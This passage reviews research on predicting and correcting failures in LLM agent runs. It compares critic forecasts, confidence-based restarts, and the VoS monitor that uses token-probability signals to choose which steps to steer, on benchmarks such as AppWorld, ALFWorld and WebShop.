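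The AUROC may also overstate how well the critic predicted the outcomes of individual runs. It comes from 1,372 steps, but the test set had only 21 tasks, so recognising a few hard ones would have raised it considerably. Even a perfect forecast would have had limited value. Intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success on HotpotQA by 4.0 to 7.7 points, whereas running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 6.7 to 11.0 points.

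Waiting until the agent has finished avoids disrupting a good run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues compared intervening during a run with restarting after it, in live tests of two models on three research benchmarks. To intervene during a run, they had the agent pause and reflect whenever its stated confidence fell below 80%. To restart after a run, they had it try again if its final confidence was below 90%, with the information that its previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten attempts in total.

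For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models on all three benchmarks. This fits the finding that confidence on these tasks becomes informative only at the end. However, the decision to restart comes after the agent has answered, so the result supports failure detection rather than forecasting. The experiment also had no version that retried regardless of confidence, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the confidence signal and how much from the extra attempts.

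### Choosing where to steer

A forecast of failure doesn't indicate which step to correct. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li and colleagues measured this directly. They took 1,864 runs from AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, went back to every step except the last, and tried four kinds of correction at each:

- a reflection by the agent on its progress towards the goal
- feedback from a critic that checks the work so far
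- a next action written by a stronger model
- advice based on a list of the agent's past failures.

The agent then continued live to the end, producing about 82,000 new outcomes. The researchers used them to score different rules for when to intervene.

Corrections could harm runs that were going well. On AppWorld, steering successful runs at a random step lowered their average score by up to 0.14 with Gemma-4-31B and 0.32 with Qwen3.6-35B, where 1 means the agent completed the task and 0 means it didn't. The corrections didn't cause all of this drop, because rerunning an agent from the same step changes some outcomes even without a correction, and a successful run's score can only stay the same or fall.

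The signals that best detected failing runs differed from those that best located steps where steering helped. P(True), the model's rating of its own output, was among the weakest failure detectors but the most consistent guide to those steps. Even so, its ranking of the steps in a failed run had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the measured benefit of advice from past failures.

Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor, VoS, to predict the benefit of steering from 14 signals based on token probabilities. VoS intervenes only when the predicted benefit exceeds a threshold, which they set so that VoS would disturb at most 5–30% of successful training runs. It raised scores in all 12 combinations of benchmark, model and timing, by 7.8 points on average. In six of them, however, it analyzed the finished run before returning to an earlier step. In the other six, where it intervened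 during the run, the average gain was 6.9 points.

This is better evidence for internal signals than the critic's interventions in Vasudev and colleagues' study, but the gains are uneven. On AppWorld, live decisions raised the score from 69.0% to 73.6% with Gemma and from 65.5% to 66.6% with Qwen. The largest live gain, from 52.5% to 71.1%, was on ALFWorld with Qwen, but steering every run once at a preset step already reached 69.0% there. The signals made more of a difference with Gemma on ALFWorld, where VoS reached 82.6% and steering every run reached 76.6%.

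An ordinary failure forecast was more useful during a run than afterwards. When the researchers trained the monitor on AppWorld to predict failure, rather than the benefit of steering as VoS does, Gemma scored 72.5% with decisions made during the run, close to 73.6% with VoS. With decisions made after the run, it scored 69.3%, compared with 73.4% with VoS. The drawback of VoS is that collecting its training data requires rerunning the agent from every step, for each new benchmark, agent and type of correction.

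### Use in deployed agents

None of these seven studies reports using internal signals to forecast failures in an agent that serves real users. Ruan and colleagues come closest to a practical design. They point out that vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, can output activations while the model runs. But its documented method writes them to shared storage and requires switching off a feature that processes long prompts in pieces. They did not measure how much delay or expense this would add.

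The studies also provide little evidence about asking for help. One of the corrections in *From Uncertainty to Action* comes from a stronger model, but no experiment sends the alarm to a person. A person who reads the log could dismiss a false alarm without disturbing the agent, which would avoid much of the harm that Vasudev and colleagues found. This would take the reader's time and cause delay. To find out whether it is worthwhile, researchers would have to measure how often people correctly dismiss false alarms and how often they can rescue failing runs.
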